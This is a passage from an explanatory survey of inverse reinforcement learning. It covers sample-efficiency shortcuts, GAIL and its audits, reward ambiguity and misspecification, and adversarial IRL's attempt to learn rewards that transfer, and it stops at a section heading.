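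Their own approach uses the demonstrations to reduce exploration. The demonstrations show which states the expert passes through, so a simulator can let the learner start practicing from one of those states. One version starts near the end of the expert's trajectories and learns the last action first, then the action before that, and so on, so the learner never has to find the end of the task by luck. For a fixed accuracy, the number of trials in each round then grows at most in proportion to T³|A|², where T is the length of the task and |A| is the number of available actions. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this bound by eight, whereas it squares the worst case for standard IRL.

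A learner that practices only from the expert's states can do badly when it has to start from the beginning and deal with the results of its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues prove that its worst-case shortfall grows with T², against T for standard IRL. Behavior cloning has the same worst case, because a small mistake can take a policy into states where it errs more. They still expect restarts to beat cloning on many tasks, since practicing through to the end shows the learner which mistakes matter. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes restarts with ordinary starts. An even mix worked best for simulated walking and running, while restarting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest. Restarts require a simulator that can begin from any chosen state, because real traffic, for example, can't be returned to an earlier state.

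*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) describes a lighter way to use the expert's states. The method adds the expert's recorded moves to the learner's memory of past experience and uses the expert's next action to improve the value estimates. The paper reports that this significantly sped up learning on standard simulated robots.

Xu and colleagues shorten the plan. From each point in the task, their program plans a limited number of steps ahead, compares the result with the next stretch of the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and moves forward one step. A longer horizon brings the plan closer to a full one but takes more computation, while a short horizon can cause the program to miss rewards beyond it. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from intermediate states.

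In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) try to keep the guarantees of the classic method without its full planning. Adversarial imitation had already avoided full planning by improving the policy only a little after each classifier update. But Diwan and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable, because the classifier's scores are useful only for correcting the latest policy.

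Their algorithm starts with a reward of zero everywhere and a policy that acts at random, which is the soft-optimal policy for that reward. It moves the reward by a step of size ε, then improves the policy only within a trust region, a small distance around the old policy. The new policy is usually not optimal for the new reward, but they prove that it is optimal for a reward that moved less far in the same direction, by ε / (1 + η), where η measures how strongly the trust region constrained the policy. The algorithm therefore pulls the reward back to that point. If ε is 0.6 and η is 2, the reward ends up moving by 0.2. The policy is then optimal for the reward again, and the learner has done only a local search.

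The proof assumes exact calculations, but the practical version uses a trained classifier to estimate how the policy's behavior differs from the expert's. It also keeps many past classifiers in memory, so it used about 7.6 gigabytes on average, compared with 1.1 for GAIL, the standard adversarial method. The learned reward was still fairly useful on its own. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the original policy reached 0.91 of the expert's score, and a new policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward reached 0.63.

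### How much the shortcuts save

| Method | Test tasks | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guided Cost Learning* | Three simulated tasks; plates and pouring on a PR2 | Earlier IRL methods that also use samples | On plates, 100% success after 90 sampled motions, against 0% after 100 |
| IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues) | Simulated robots; Atari games | For speed, ordinary Q-learning on Atari | About 300,000 steps, against more than 1 million |
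| FILTER (Swamy and colleagues) | Simulated locomotion and two ant mazes | An improved version of GAIL | Found strong policies significantly faster on four of five tasks |
| Trust Region IRL (Diwan and colleagues) | Five standard simulated robots; simulated Unitree Go2 and G1 robots | GAIL and other imitation methods | 2.4 times GAIL's overall score, but 40–60% more time per step than GAIL on Ant |

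None of these experiments includes a method that plans fully after every reward update, so none measures the saving that the shortcuts were meant to provide. The omission is understandable, because *Guided Cost Learning* calls even an approximate inner loop impractical for its tasks, and Diwan and colleagues say the full version takes too much computation for most real-world applications. But the figures in the table can't replace the missing comparison, because the factor of 2.4 for Trust Region IRL is a difference in how well the policies performed, and the factor of three for IQ-Learn compares it with a different kind of learning.

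A method that needs fewer simulated steps can still take longer to train, because speed also depends on how well the method uses the hardware. Diwan and colleagues ran most methods on thousands of simulated steps in parallel. The algorithm that usually trains IQ-Learn's policy on continuous actions makes poor use of parallel simulation, and without it IQ-Learn and a later variant took 12 to 18 hours to train, about eight to ten times the average for the other methods.

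By 2026, the compute needed for the inner loop is no longer a good enough reason to rule out IRL where a fast simulator exists. A learner can recover a reward and a policy together in roughly one run of reinforcement learning. Trust Region IRL took 71 to 82 seconds per million steps on Ant, compared with 51 for GAIL. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single paper that tested only in simulation.

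The objection is still strong when there is no simulator. A physical robot taking 20 actions a second, the rate *Guided Cost Learning* used for its simulated arm, would need almost 14 hours for a million steps, not counting resets and breakages. Behavior cloning can avoid this robot time because it can learn from the recordings alone.

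## Did neural networks remove the need for hand-made features?

Neural networks removed much of the work of designing features, but they required much more tuning. In early IRL, a person had to list everything the reward might depend on. A neural network can find useful combinations of its inputs by itself, though someone still has to choose the inputs. The most influential neural method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), was not designed to recover the demonstrator's reward.

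### What a list of features leaves out

In early IRL the reward was usually a weighted sum of features, and the learner could adjust only the weights. If a driver cared about something that no feature measured, the learner had to attribute her choices to the features it had. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward for driving may be "our personal happiness", which is hard to compute from the positions of cars.

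*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* documents one such list. Ziebart and three colleagues modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments and collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They chose to describe each segment by its road type, speed and number of lanes, and to classify turns as straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. This gave 22 features for each route, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but none of the 22 features measures any of these directly.

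The list of features still predicted routes fairly well. On trips held back from training, the route that the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rated most likely shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. A simpler model that always predicted the fastest route averaged 72.4%. Road type and turns presumably correlate with stress and safety well enough to stand in for them.

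Hand-made features can also stand in for the wrong thing. Suppose the commuter avoids a steep hill because her car struggles on it. The hill road takes 12 minutes and has one left turn, while the way around takes 16 minutes and has none. The learner has only two features, minutes and left turns. If each minute lowers the reward by one point, the reward can account for her detour only if each left turn lowers it by more than four. On a later trip over flat ground, she can drive for 10 minutes with two left turns or 17 minutes with none. The learned reward scores the quick route below −18 and the slow one at −17, so a planner would choose the slow one, although she would happily have taken the quick one.

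More recordings would show that something was wrong, because no single cost for left turns fits both trips, but collecting them would not add the hill to the list of features.

### Rewards computed by a neural network

Researchers first tried to automate part of the feature design. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combined hand-made features into logical rules, such as "near a school and after dark". This allowed more complicated rewards, but only those that such rules could describe compactly.

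*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that maps a state's features to its reward. Training follows the same loop as in the linear version, including the compute-heavy planning, but adjusts the network instead of the sum's weights.

In one of their tests, they colored each cell of a grid red or blue at random and gave the learner nine features for each cell, the colors of the 3-by-3 block around it. The reward was positive if exactly four of the nine were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the features can't represent this reward, because each extra blue cell adds or subtracts a fixed amount no matter how many others are blue. The network learned the pattern accurately and clearly beat both the linear method and an earlier nonlinear one. On an easier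 grid, the earlier nonlinear method needed fewer demonstrations, but the network caught up as the number grew.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then withheld the prepared features and supplied only a map of which object was in each cell. A deeper network learned the spatial relationships from this map. It needed more demonstrations but approached the accuracy it had reached with ideal features. However, the tests used toy grids, and the researchers still chose what the map contained. If a map omits elevation, adding layers won't let a network learn that the commuter dislikes hills.

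### GAIL's two-player game

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether someone who only wants a policy needs to learn a reward first. They proved that if IRL may choose any reward, planning with the reward it learns gives a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. GAIL therefore trains a policy to match those frequencies directly. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches only the totals of hand-listed features, whereas GAIL trains a neural network to detect any difference between the policy's behavior and the expert's.

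GAIL sets a policy π against a classifier D:

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

D(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. The classifier is trained to raise the total by telling the two apart, and the policy is trained to lower it by producing behavior that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets its weight in the total. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks.

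In each round of training, the program runs the policy in a simulator, updates the classifier on the new behavior and the demonstrations, and then improves the policy by a small step, using −log D as the reward.

This reward depends on the current policy as well as the expert. Suppose the commuter turns left at a junction on 30% of mornings and goes straight on 70%, while the policy turns left 10% of the time and goes straight 90%. If both reach the junction equally often, the best possible classifier gives the left turn a D of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25 and going straight a D of about 0.56. The rewards are then 1.39 for turning left and 0.58 for going straight, so the policy learns to turn left more often. Turning left earns more because the policy has been doing it less often than the commuter does, not because she prefers it.

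Once the policy matches her, D is 0.5 for both actions and both earn 0.69. Arulkumaran and Lillrank note in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) that a classifier trained to optimality returns 0.5 for both learner and expert. If the city then closed the bridge, a planner could not use these scores to choose among the remaining routes. In practice, training stops short of a perfect match, so the scores may retain some information, but nothing in the objective preserves it. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes what GAIL learns as a surrogate that measures similarity to the expert. A later variant, adversarial IRL, changed the form of the classifier to recover a reward that could transfer.

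### How well GAIL imitated with little data

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained expert policies by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward, then recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioral cloning and with a method that matches features in the style of Abbeel and Ng. GAIL and the feature-matching method used the same policy network architecture and had the same amount of practice in the simulator.

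| Simulated robot | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
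| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm) | 4 | −11.0 | Not reported | −67.2 | −4.1 |

The feature-matching column is the best evidence that neural networks helped. A fixed list of features was enough on Hopper. But on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, feature matching stayed far below the expert however many demonstrations it had, and on Ant it did worse than acting at random. GAIL came much closer to the expert or surpassed it on those three tasks.

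GAIL's advantage over cloning was large with four demonstrations and much smaller with 25 on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The exception was Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations there, cloning did well and GAIL did worse than a random policy, which scored −43.2.

The comparison put cloning at some disadvantage. Ho and Ermon set aside 30% of its data to decide when to stop training, which left about 140 training examples from four demonstrations. The demonstrations were also sparser than real recordings. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues say they follow GAIL and later work in keeping only every twentieth state-action pair, to make the tasks harder. Arulkumaran and Lillrank see little practical reason for this, since someone who has recorded a whole demonstration would normally use all of it.

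GAIL also used 25 million simulated state-action pairs on Hopper and 75 million on Humanoid, while cloning used none. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is about as much as reinforcement learning needed to train the experts from the true reward. GAIL therefore needs fewer demonstrations than cloning but much more simulation, so it is worthwhile only where simulation is easy to run. Highway driving was one such case. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that a model based on GAIL beat rule-based and supervised models in a realistic simulator and changed lanes at rates similar to those of human drivers.

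### What the later audits found

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to GAIL but had rarely compared them under the same conditions. Orsini and colleagues put most of these variants in one program and trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. They first trained over 120,000 agents with random values for 57 settings, discarded the clearly bad options, and then trained more than 250,000 agents with different values for the remaining 43 settings. They trained the other agents in further experiments.

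Some settings that papers barely mention had large effects. Rescaling each input to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one often changed performance more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm did, and it could help or hurt a lot depending on the task. Without certain safeguards against overfitting, the best learning rate for the classifier was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

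The formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward can also contain a hidden assumption about the task. GAIL's −log D is always positive, so every extra step adds reward. On tasks where an attempt ends when the robot falls, this rewards staying upright even if the motion looks nothing like the expert's. Orsini and colleagues found that this formula did much better than the alternatives on such tasks, and that the advantage disappeared once they corrected for the length of the attempts. They conclude that the bias, not imitation, was responsible for much of the learning. On a task where finishing early is good, the same formula would reward delay. A designer who chooses the formula therefore supplies knowledge about the goal, much as the designer of a feature list did.

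Orsini and colleagues' most worrying conclusion was that artificial demonstrations, which most earlier experiments had used, including Ho and Ermon's, are a poor substitute for human ones. They had human recordings for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, and compared them with artificial recordings of the same tasks. With human recordings, a different reward formula worked best, the classifier had to be smaller and more constrained, and it did better when it wasn't given the demonstrator's actions.

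The conclusion is plausible, because people pause to think and don't always do the same thing in the same situation. But it rests on only two tasks, and the human recordings had other peculiarities. People could stop when they thought the task was done, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps, and some of the hammering recordings looked like failures.

That study covered only adversarial methods. Arulkumaran and Lillrank also included cloning and several non-adversarial alternatives, and gave each method 20 tuning trials on each of four simulated robots. The table shows results for three of their seven methods, along with the demonstrations' average score.

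| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL, modified | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |

GMMIL, which did best overall and was the most reliable of the newer methods, rewards the policy for state-action pairs that resemble the expert's and, optionally, penalizes those that resemble the policy's own recent ones. It measures resemblance with a fixed formula instead of a classifier, so it cannot learn which features matter for its reward. On Hopper, GMMIL used about 14.5 gigabytes of memory, against 0.6 for GAIL. Cloning took 18 seconds to train on the same task, while GAIL took about 44 minutes.

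Arulkumaran and Lillrank sensibly recommend trying non-adversarial methods first, but their scores don't show that GAIL is bad in general. They kept only every twentieth step from a dataset of a million, which still gave cloning far more data than it had in Ho and Ermon's tests. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm was also weak on Walker2D, where it scored only 536 even with the true reward. Orsini and colleagues, who included stronger algorithms, got excellent results from adversarial imitation on the same four types of robot.

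Both audits are five years old, and newer methods such as Trust Region IRL have outperformed GAIL in simulation. The tests have changed less. *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 post by the makers of a software library, still treats GAIL as one of the methods worth implementing. The library's first release supports only simulated tasks in which the program receives a prepared list of numbers describing the state. Success on such tasks is weak evidence that a network could find the right features in camera images of a real street.

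With neural networks, a designer no longer has to guess which combinations of inputs matter. Tuning replaced only part of feature design, though, since people still choose the inputs. Bad settings are also harder to spot than missing features. An engineer who knows how to drive can notice that a list of road features leaves out hills, but that knowledge won't reveal that a classifier's learning rate is 100 times too high. Both audits chose their settings by checking agents against the task's true reward, which people who turn to IRL don't have.

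## Can behavior reveal the reward behind it?

Behavior alone can't reveal a unique reward. Many different rewards lead to the same behavior, even if the learner knows exactly how the person turns a reward into actions. This problem is called reward ambiguity. The learner may also be wrong about how the person chooses actions, for example by assuming that she plans perfectly when she is impatient or forgetful. Watching her in different settings can remove most of the ambiguity, but it can't separate her goals from her mistakes unless the learner assumes something about how people plan.

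### Two rewards for one choice

Some of the ambiguity is trivial. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it does no harm that a learner can't rule this out. Potential shaping causes more trouble, because it moves rewards earlier or later without changing which behavior is best. It uses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward to

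r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step's reward gains the discounted potential of the next state and loses the potential of the current one. Over a whole trajectory, these amounts cancel except at the first and last states. If the last state has zero potential, the return of every trajectory from the same start changes by the same amount, so the best trajectory stays the best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit potential shaping to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

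Suppose someone stands in a hallway, A, with two doors. The left door leads to room L, where exiting gives a reward of 10, and the right door leads to room R, where exiting gives a reward of 4. There is no discounting (γ = 1). Let Φ be 10 in L, 4 in R and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Change from shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, from A to L | 0 | +10 − 0 | 10 |
| Right, from A to R | 0 | +4 − 0 | 4 |
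| Exit from L | 10 | +0 − 10 | 0 |
| Exit from R | 4 | +0 − 4 | 0 |

Under either reward, going left earns 10 in total and going right earns 4. She therefore goes left, and a recording of her choices fits both rewards equally well.

Now someone swaps the doors, so that left leads to R and right leads to L. The learner has stored each reward by state and action, as r(s, a), so the shaped reward is still 10 for the left door and 4 for the right. A planner using the true reward goes right and receives 10, while one using the shaped reward goes left, ends up in R and receives a true reward of 4.

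The 1999 theorem still holds, but it applies only if someone recalculates the shaping for the new layout, which would give 4 for the left door and 10 for the right. The learner can't do this because it has neither Φ nor any indication that its reward contains shaping.

Storing rewards by state, action and next state doesn't solve the problem. The learner would then have a reward of 10 for going left into L but no evidence about going left into R, which never happened. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old ones, one can choose any average rewards for the actions and find a reward function that produces them and still fits the old behavior perfectly.

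### How much the demonstrations leave open

As long as the doors stay where they are, a planner goes left under either reward. Skalse and colleagues generalize this into a test. Evidence is good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits the evidence gives the same result for that purpose. Most of the kinds of evidence they study are good enough for finding the best behavior in an unchanged environment.

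Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when the goal is only to copy behavior in the setting where it was recorded, but cloning can do that without learning a reward. The best reason to use IRL is to apply the learned reward in a different setting, where the ambiguity does cause problems.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how large the ambiguity is for the soft-optimal policies of maximum-entropy IRL. Such a policy reveals how much better one action is than another in the same state, but it reveals nothing about V(s), the value of the state itself. Cao and colleagues prove that one can choose V freely, and that each choice gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy:

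r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × average of V(s′)

Changing V in this formula has the same effect as potential shaping. On a map with 10,000 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40,000 numbers. The policy determines only 30,000 of them, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 10,000, one for each state, remain undetermined no matter how many trips the learner watches.

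Other kinds of evidence leave more or less open. The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that would leave the evidence the same |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly optimal person | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of a person who errs less often when more is at stake | Potential shaping, and changes that preserve each action's average reward |
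| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to steps that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories and any parts of them | Only changes to impossible steps |

A perfect demonstrator reveals less about the reward than an imperfect one. If the commuter takes the bridge every morning, the learner can conclude only that the bridge is at least as good as the ring road. If she takes it on 80% of mornings, and her choices follow the maximum-entropy model, the bridge is better by log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4 points. The results in the comparison rows depend just as heavily on an exact model of how people make errors. Without noise, comparisons show only which option is better, not by how much.

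### Using more than one setting

The doors also show how a second setting can help. Suppose the person chooses in the maximum-entropy way, so the learner can tell from her rare mistakes how many points separate the two routes. With the original doors, she behaves as if the left route were 6 points better:

(left door + exit from L) − (right door + exit from R) = 6

After the swap, once she knows about it, she behaves as if the left route were 6 points worse:

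(left door + exit from R) − (right door + exit from L) = −6

Adding the two equations shows that the doors give equal rewards, and subtracting them shows that the exit from L gives 6 more reward than the exit from R. The shaped reward predicts a difference of +6 in both layouts, so the second layout rules it out. The learner still can't determine the absolute reward for either exit, but this affects neither choice.

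Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two people share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics, or discount the future at different rates, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Different discount rates work because they separate early rewards from late ones. Someone who discounts the points at the exit by half would see a gap of 3 points between the original doors under the true reward, but still 6 under the shaped one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question for two or three experts, including two in the same environment who differ only in their discount factors.

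The environments must be sufficiently different. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments can't identify the reward if one shaping in the first and another in the second would make the shaped rewards identical. A second building with the same layout, for example, would add no information about the reward. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. These policy errors are hard to avoid. In the doors example, the person makes the wrong choice only about once in 400 attempts, so the learner would need thousands of attempts to estimate the 6-point gap well.

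Observing a person under a deadline can sometimes replace observing them in a second environment. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues for deterministic tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. A person with one step left considers only the immediate reward (and any known final reward), while someone with ten steps left also considers the future. Comparing their choices helps separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics and show that it requires enough variety in the paths a person can take. If the person always passes through groups of states in a fixed cycle, for example, one can move reward from one group to the next without affecting any choice.

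These theorems are encouraging, but they assume that the reward stays the same across settings and that the learner knows each policy exactly. A carmaker can easily record drivers in two cities, but it can't be sure they want the same things.

A learner with data from only one setting has to choose among the rewards that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits, which often fails in new settings. Others choose the policy that loses least under the worst reward that fits, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute. The rest, which Lazzati and Metelli favor, average over the rewards that fit. They also show that the usual starting assumption, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more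 likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They propose an alternative that avoids this.

Averaging can't supply missing information, although it is a sensible method. In the doors example, the data show that the left route is 6 points better, but not how much of the difference comes from the door and how much from the exit. A learner that treats every split as equally likely will, on average, credit 3 points to each. After the swap, it will rate the two doors equally, although one leads to 10 points and the other to 4.

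Bayesian IRL at least represents this uncertainty as a distribution over rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that this distribution helps with designing safe policies and deciding what to ask next. When several rewards remain plausible, for example, a system could ask before acting.

### Separating goals from mistakes

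All of these results assume that the learner knows how the person turns a reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all her biases and limitations. The learner has to work out both the reward and the planner from the complete policy.

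If the planner is unknown, any reward can fit any behavior, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. A commuter might want to reach work quickly, or she might want to visit the zoo but have a planner that always sends her to the office. Observing behavior in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can ignore the reward in all of them.

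The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that turns every wish into a trip to the office seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then give three absurd explanations that are very short once one has a program for the person's behavior:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply outputs her behavior.
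- She gets one point for each action she takes, and her planner always picks the action with the most points.
- She loses one point for each action she takes, and her planner always picks the action with the fewest points.

Every correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior, so none can be much shorter than these. A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule them out.

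Behavior can't determine the sign of the reward either. If a planner and a reward explain the behavior, reversing both produces the same behavior with a program of almost the same length. The commuter may avoid queues because she dislikes them and plans well, or because she loves them and reliably chooses the plan that is worst for her. A system based on the second explanation would direct her to congested roads in an attempt to help.

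Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that he probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, from his confidence, that he has them. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

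People would normally settle this by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behavior this way already requires many assumptions about her. The details of her reasoning could also help, if an observer could tell which parts represent the odds and which represent Bob's confidence.

The last part of their argument is less secure. They conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to say how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include many facts like this. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures,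 and even for one person at different times.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that a reasonable explanation is complicated. If the conjecture is wrong, the reasonable explanation might be about as short as the absurd ones. The choice of programming language could then determine which is shortest, even though it has nothing to do with what the person wants.

### Small errors in the model of a person

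In practice, IRL methods assume a particular planner, usually a person who acts optimally or nearly so. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine what happens if that assumption is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

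| Small error | What can happen to the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| In the observed policy | A distance of almost 1 from the true reward |
| In the assumed discount factor | A distance of at least 0.5 |
| In the assumed dynamics | A distance of at least 0.5 |
| In how random the person's choices are | No change in the ranking of policies |

When a person's choices are close to even, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. A commuter who takes the bridge on 50.1% of mornings may have the opposite preference from one who takes it on 49.9%, and we couldn't tell them apart from any realistic recording of their choices. Inferring the wrong preference does little harm if the commuter barely cares which road she takes, but it could do much more if she cares and often chooses carelessly.

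The result for the discount factor follows from potential shaping. Suppose the commuter's true discount factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. The learner will treat any shaping with a factor of 0.98 as harmless, but it isn't harmless for her. If the potential is 1,000 at one junction and 0 elsewhere, the mismatch adds a false penalty of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000, or 10 points, every time she reaches that junction. Raising the potential can make this penalty arbitrarily large, however close the two discount factors are.

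As with the doors, the learned reward is safe to use for copying. A planner with the same wrong discount factor and the same dynamics as the learner reproduces the behavior exactly. The error appears when someone uses the reward with the correct discount factor or in a new setting.

Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want. The results show that a learner can't guarantee a good answer without a perfect model of the person. But this is a worst-case result, since a single badly misjudged reward is enough to break the guarantee, and it doesn't show how often a real IRL system would make such an error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the rewards a learner may consider could avoid some of the problems. For instance, a learner that favored small reward values would be unlikely to choose a reward with a potential of 1,000. But the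 limits also have to leave room for the true reward, which nobody knows in advance.

In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate write that the standard models of behavior are well known to be wrong in most applications. They write that researchers can improve these models by adding known biases by hand or by trying to learn the planner from data.

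### Would modest assumptions be enough?

People work out one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Since behavior alone can't reveal those goals, they must share assumptions about what people want and how people fail. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, despite their result, a machine with a small set of such assumptions could learn the rest from enough data.

Two ordinary assumptions exclude all the absurd explanations above. The first is that people usually choose the better of two simple options when the difference is large and obvious. This excludes a commuter who loves queues but always avoids them, and a planner that ignores the reward. The second is that people care about a few general things, such as time and money, rather than separately about each action in each situation. This excludes a reward that gives the commuter one point for whatever she does. The hand-made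 feature lists of early IRL imposed a similar restriction, although their designers chose them for other reasons.

The reply convincingly answers the claim that any reward is possible, but it answers Skalse and Abate less convincingly, because assumptions that exclude absurd rewards may still leave a learner with a wrong one. If the commuter takes the bridge only out of habit, a learner that assumes she plans well will conclude that she likes the bridge. Agreement between people doesn't prove them right, since they may share the same blind spots.

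How much this matters depends on the task. Experienced drivers on familiar roads mostly do what they mean to do, so a model that treats them as nearly rational may be accurate enough. Armstrong and Mindermann expect IRL to work less well on tasks that people find hard, where mistakes are common and systematic. Those are also the tasks where people would benefit most from a machine that could infer what they wanted instead of copying what they did.

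## Did learned rewards transfer to new situations?

Learned rewards have transferred to new dynamics in simulation, but only when researchers chose the form of the reward and the training algorithm with some care. Rewards from the standard methods often fail when new starting points or goals take the agent away from the demonstrated states.

If the commuter sets off from a friend's house or drives to the airport, the roads and her preferences stay the same. If the city closes the bridge, the dynamics change, because the same turn now leads somewhere else. If a carmaker uses her reward in another city or for another driver, the preferences may change too, and if they do, even a perfectly inferred reward can be wrong.

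### How adversarial IRL separates the reward from the dynamics

The best-known attempt to learn a reward that survives a change of dynamics is adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like GAIL, it trains a policy against a classifier. Unlike GAIL, it puts the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier's formula:

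D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and f is a learned score. As in GAIL, D is 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert. This formula gives 0.5 only when exp f equals π(a | s), so f still contains information about the expert. If the commuter turns left at a junction on 30% of mornings and goes straight on 70%, f is log 0.3 (about −1.20) for turning left and log 0.7 (about −0.36) for going straight.

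These scores show how good each action is on the old map, so they are no more use on a new map than a cloned policy. AIRL therefore splits the score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward for being in a state. The other two terms are potential shaping, with h as the potential. Ideally, training fits h to the long-run value of each state, which depends on the dynamics, and g to the true reward plus a constant. The user then discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new setting.

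This can work because g depends only on the current state. Shaping also depends on the next state, so g can include it only if every state that might come next has the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, all the potentials must be equal, and equal potentials add only a constant to the reward.

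The argument needs several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Chains of links connect all the states.
- The dynamics are deterministic, for the proof that AIRL itself recovers the reward.
- The expert behaves as the model assumes, and training finds the best possible classifier and policy.

The first condition, that the reward depends only on the state, fails for a commuter who dislikes left turns, unless the state records the turn she has just made. Restricting the reward to states can also hurt plain imitation. On the simulated HalfCheetah task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward. The expert scored 1,811. On three other tasks, the drop in score was small.

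### The changed maze and the disabled ant

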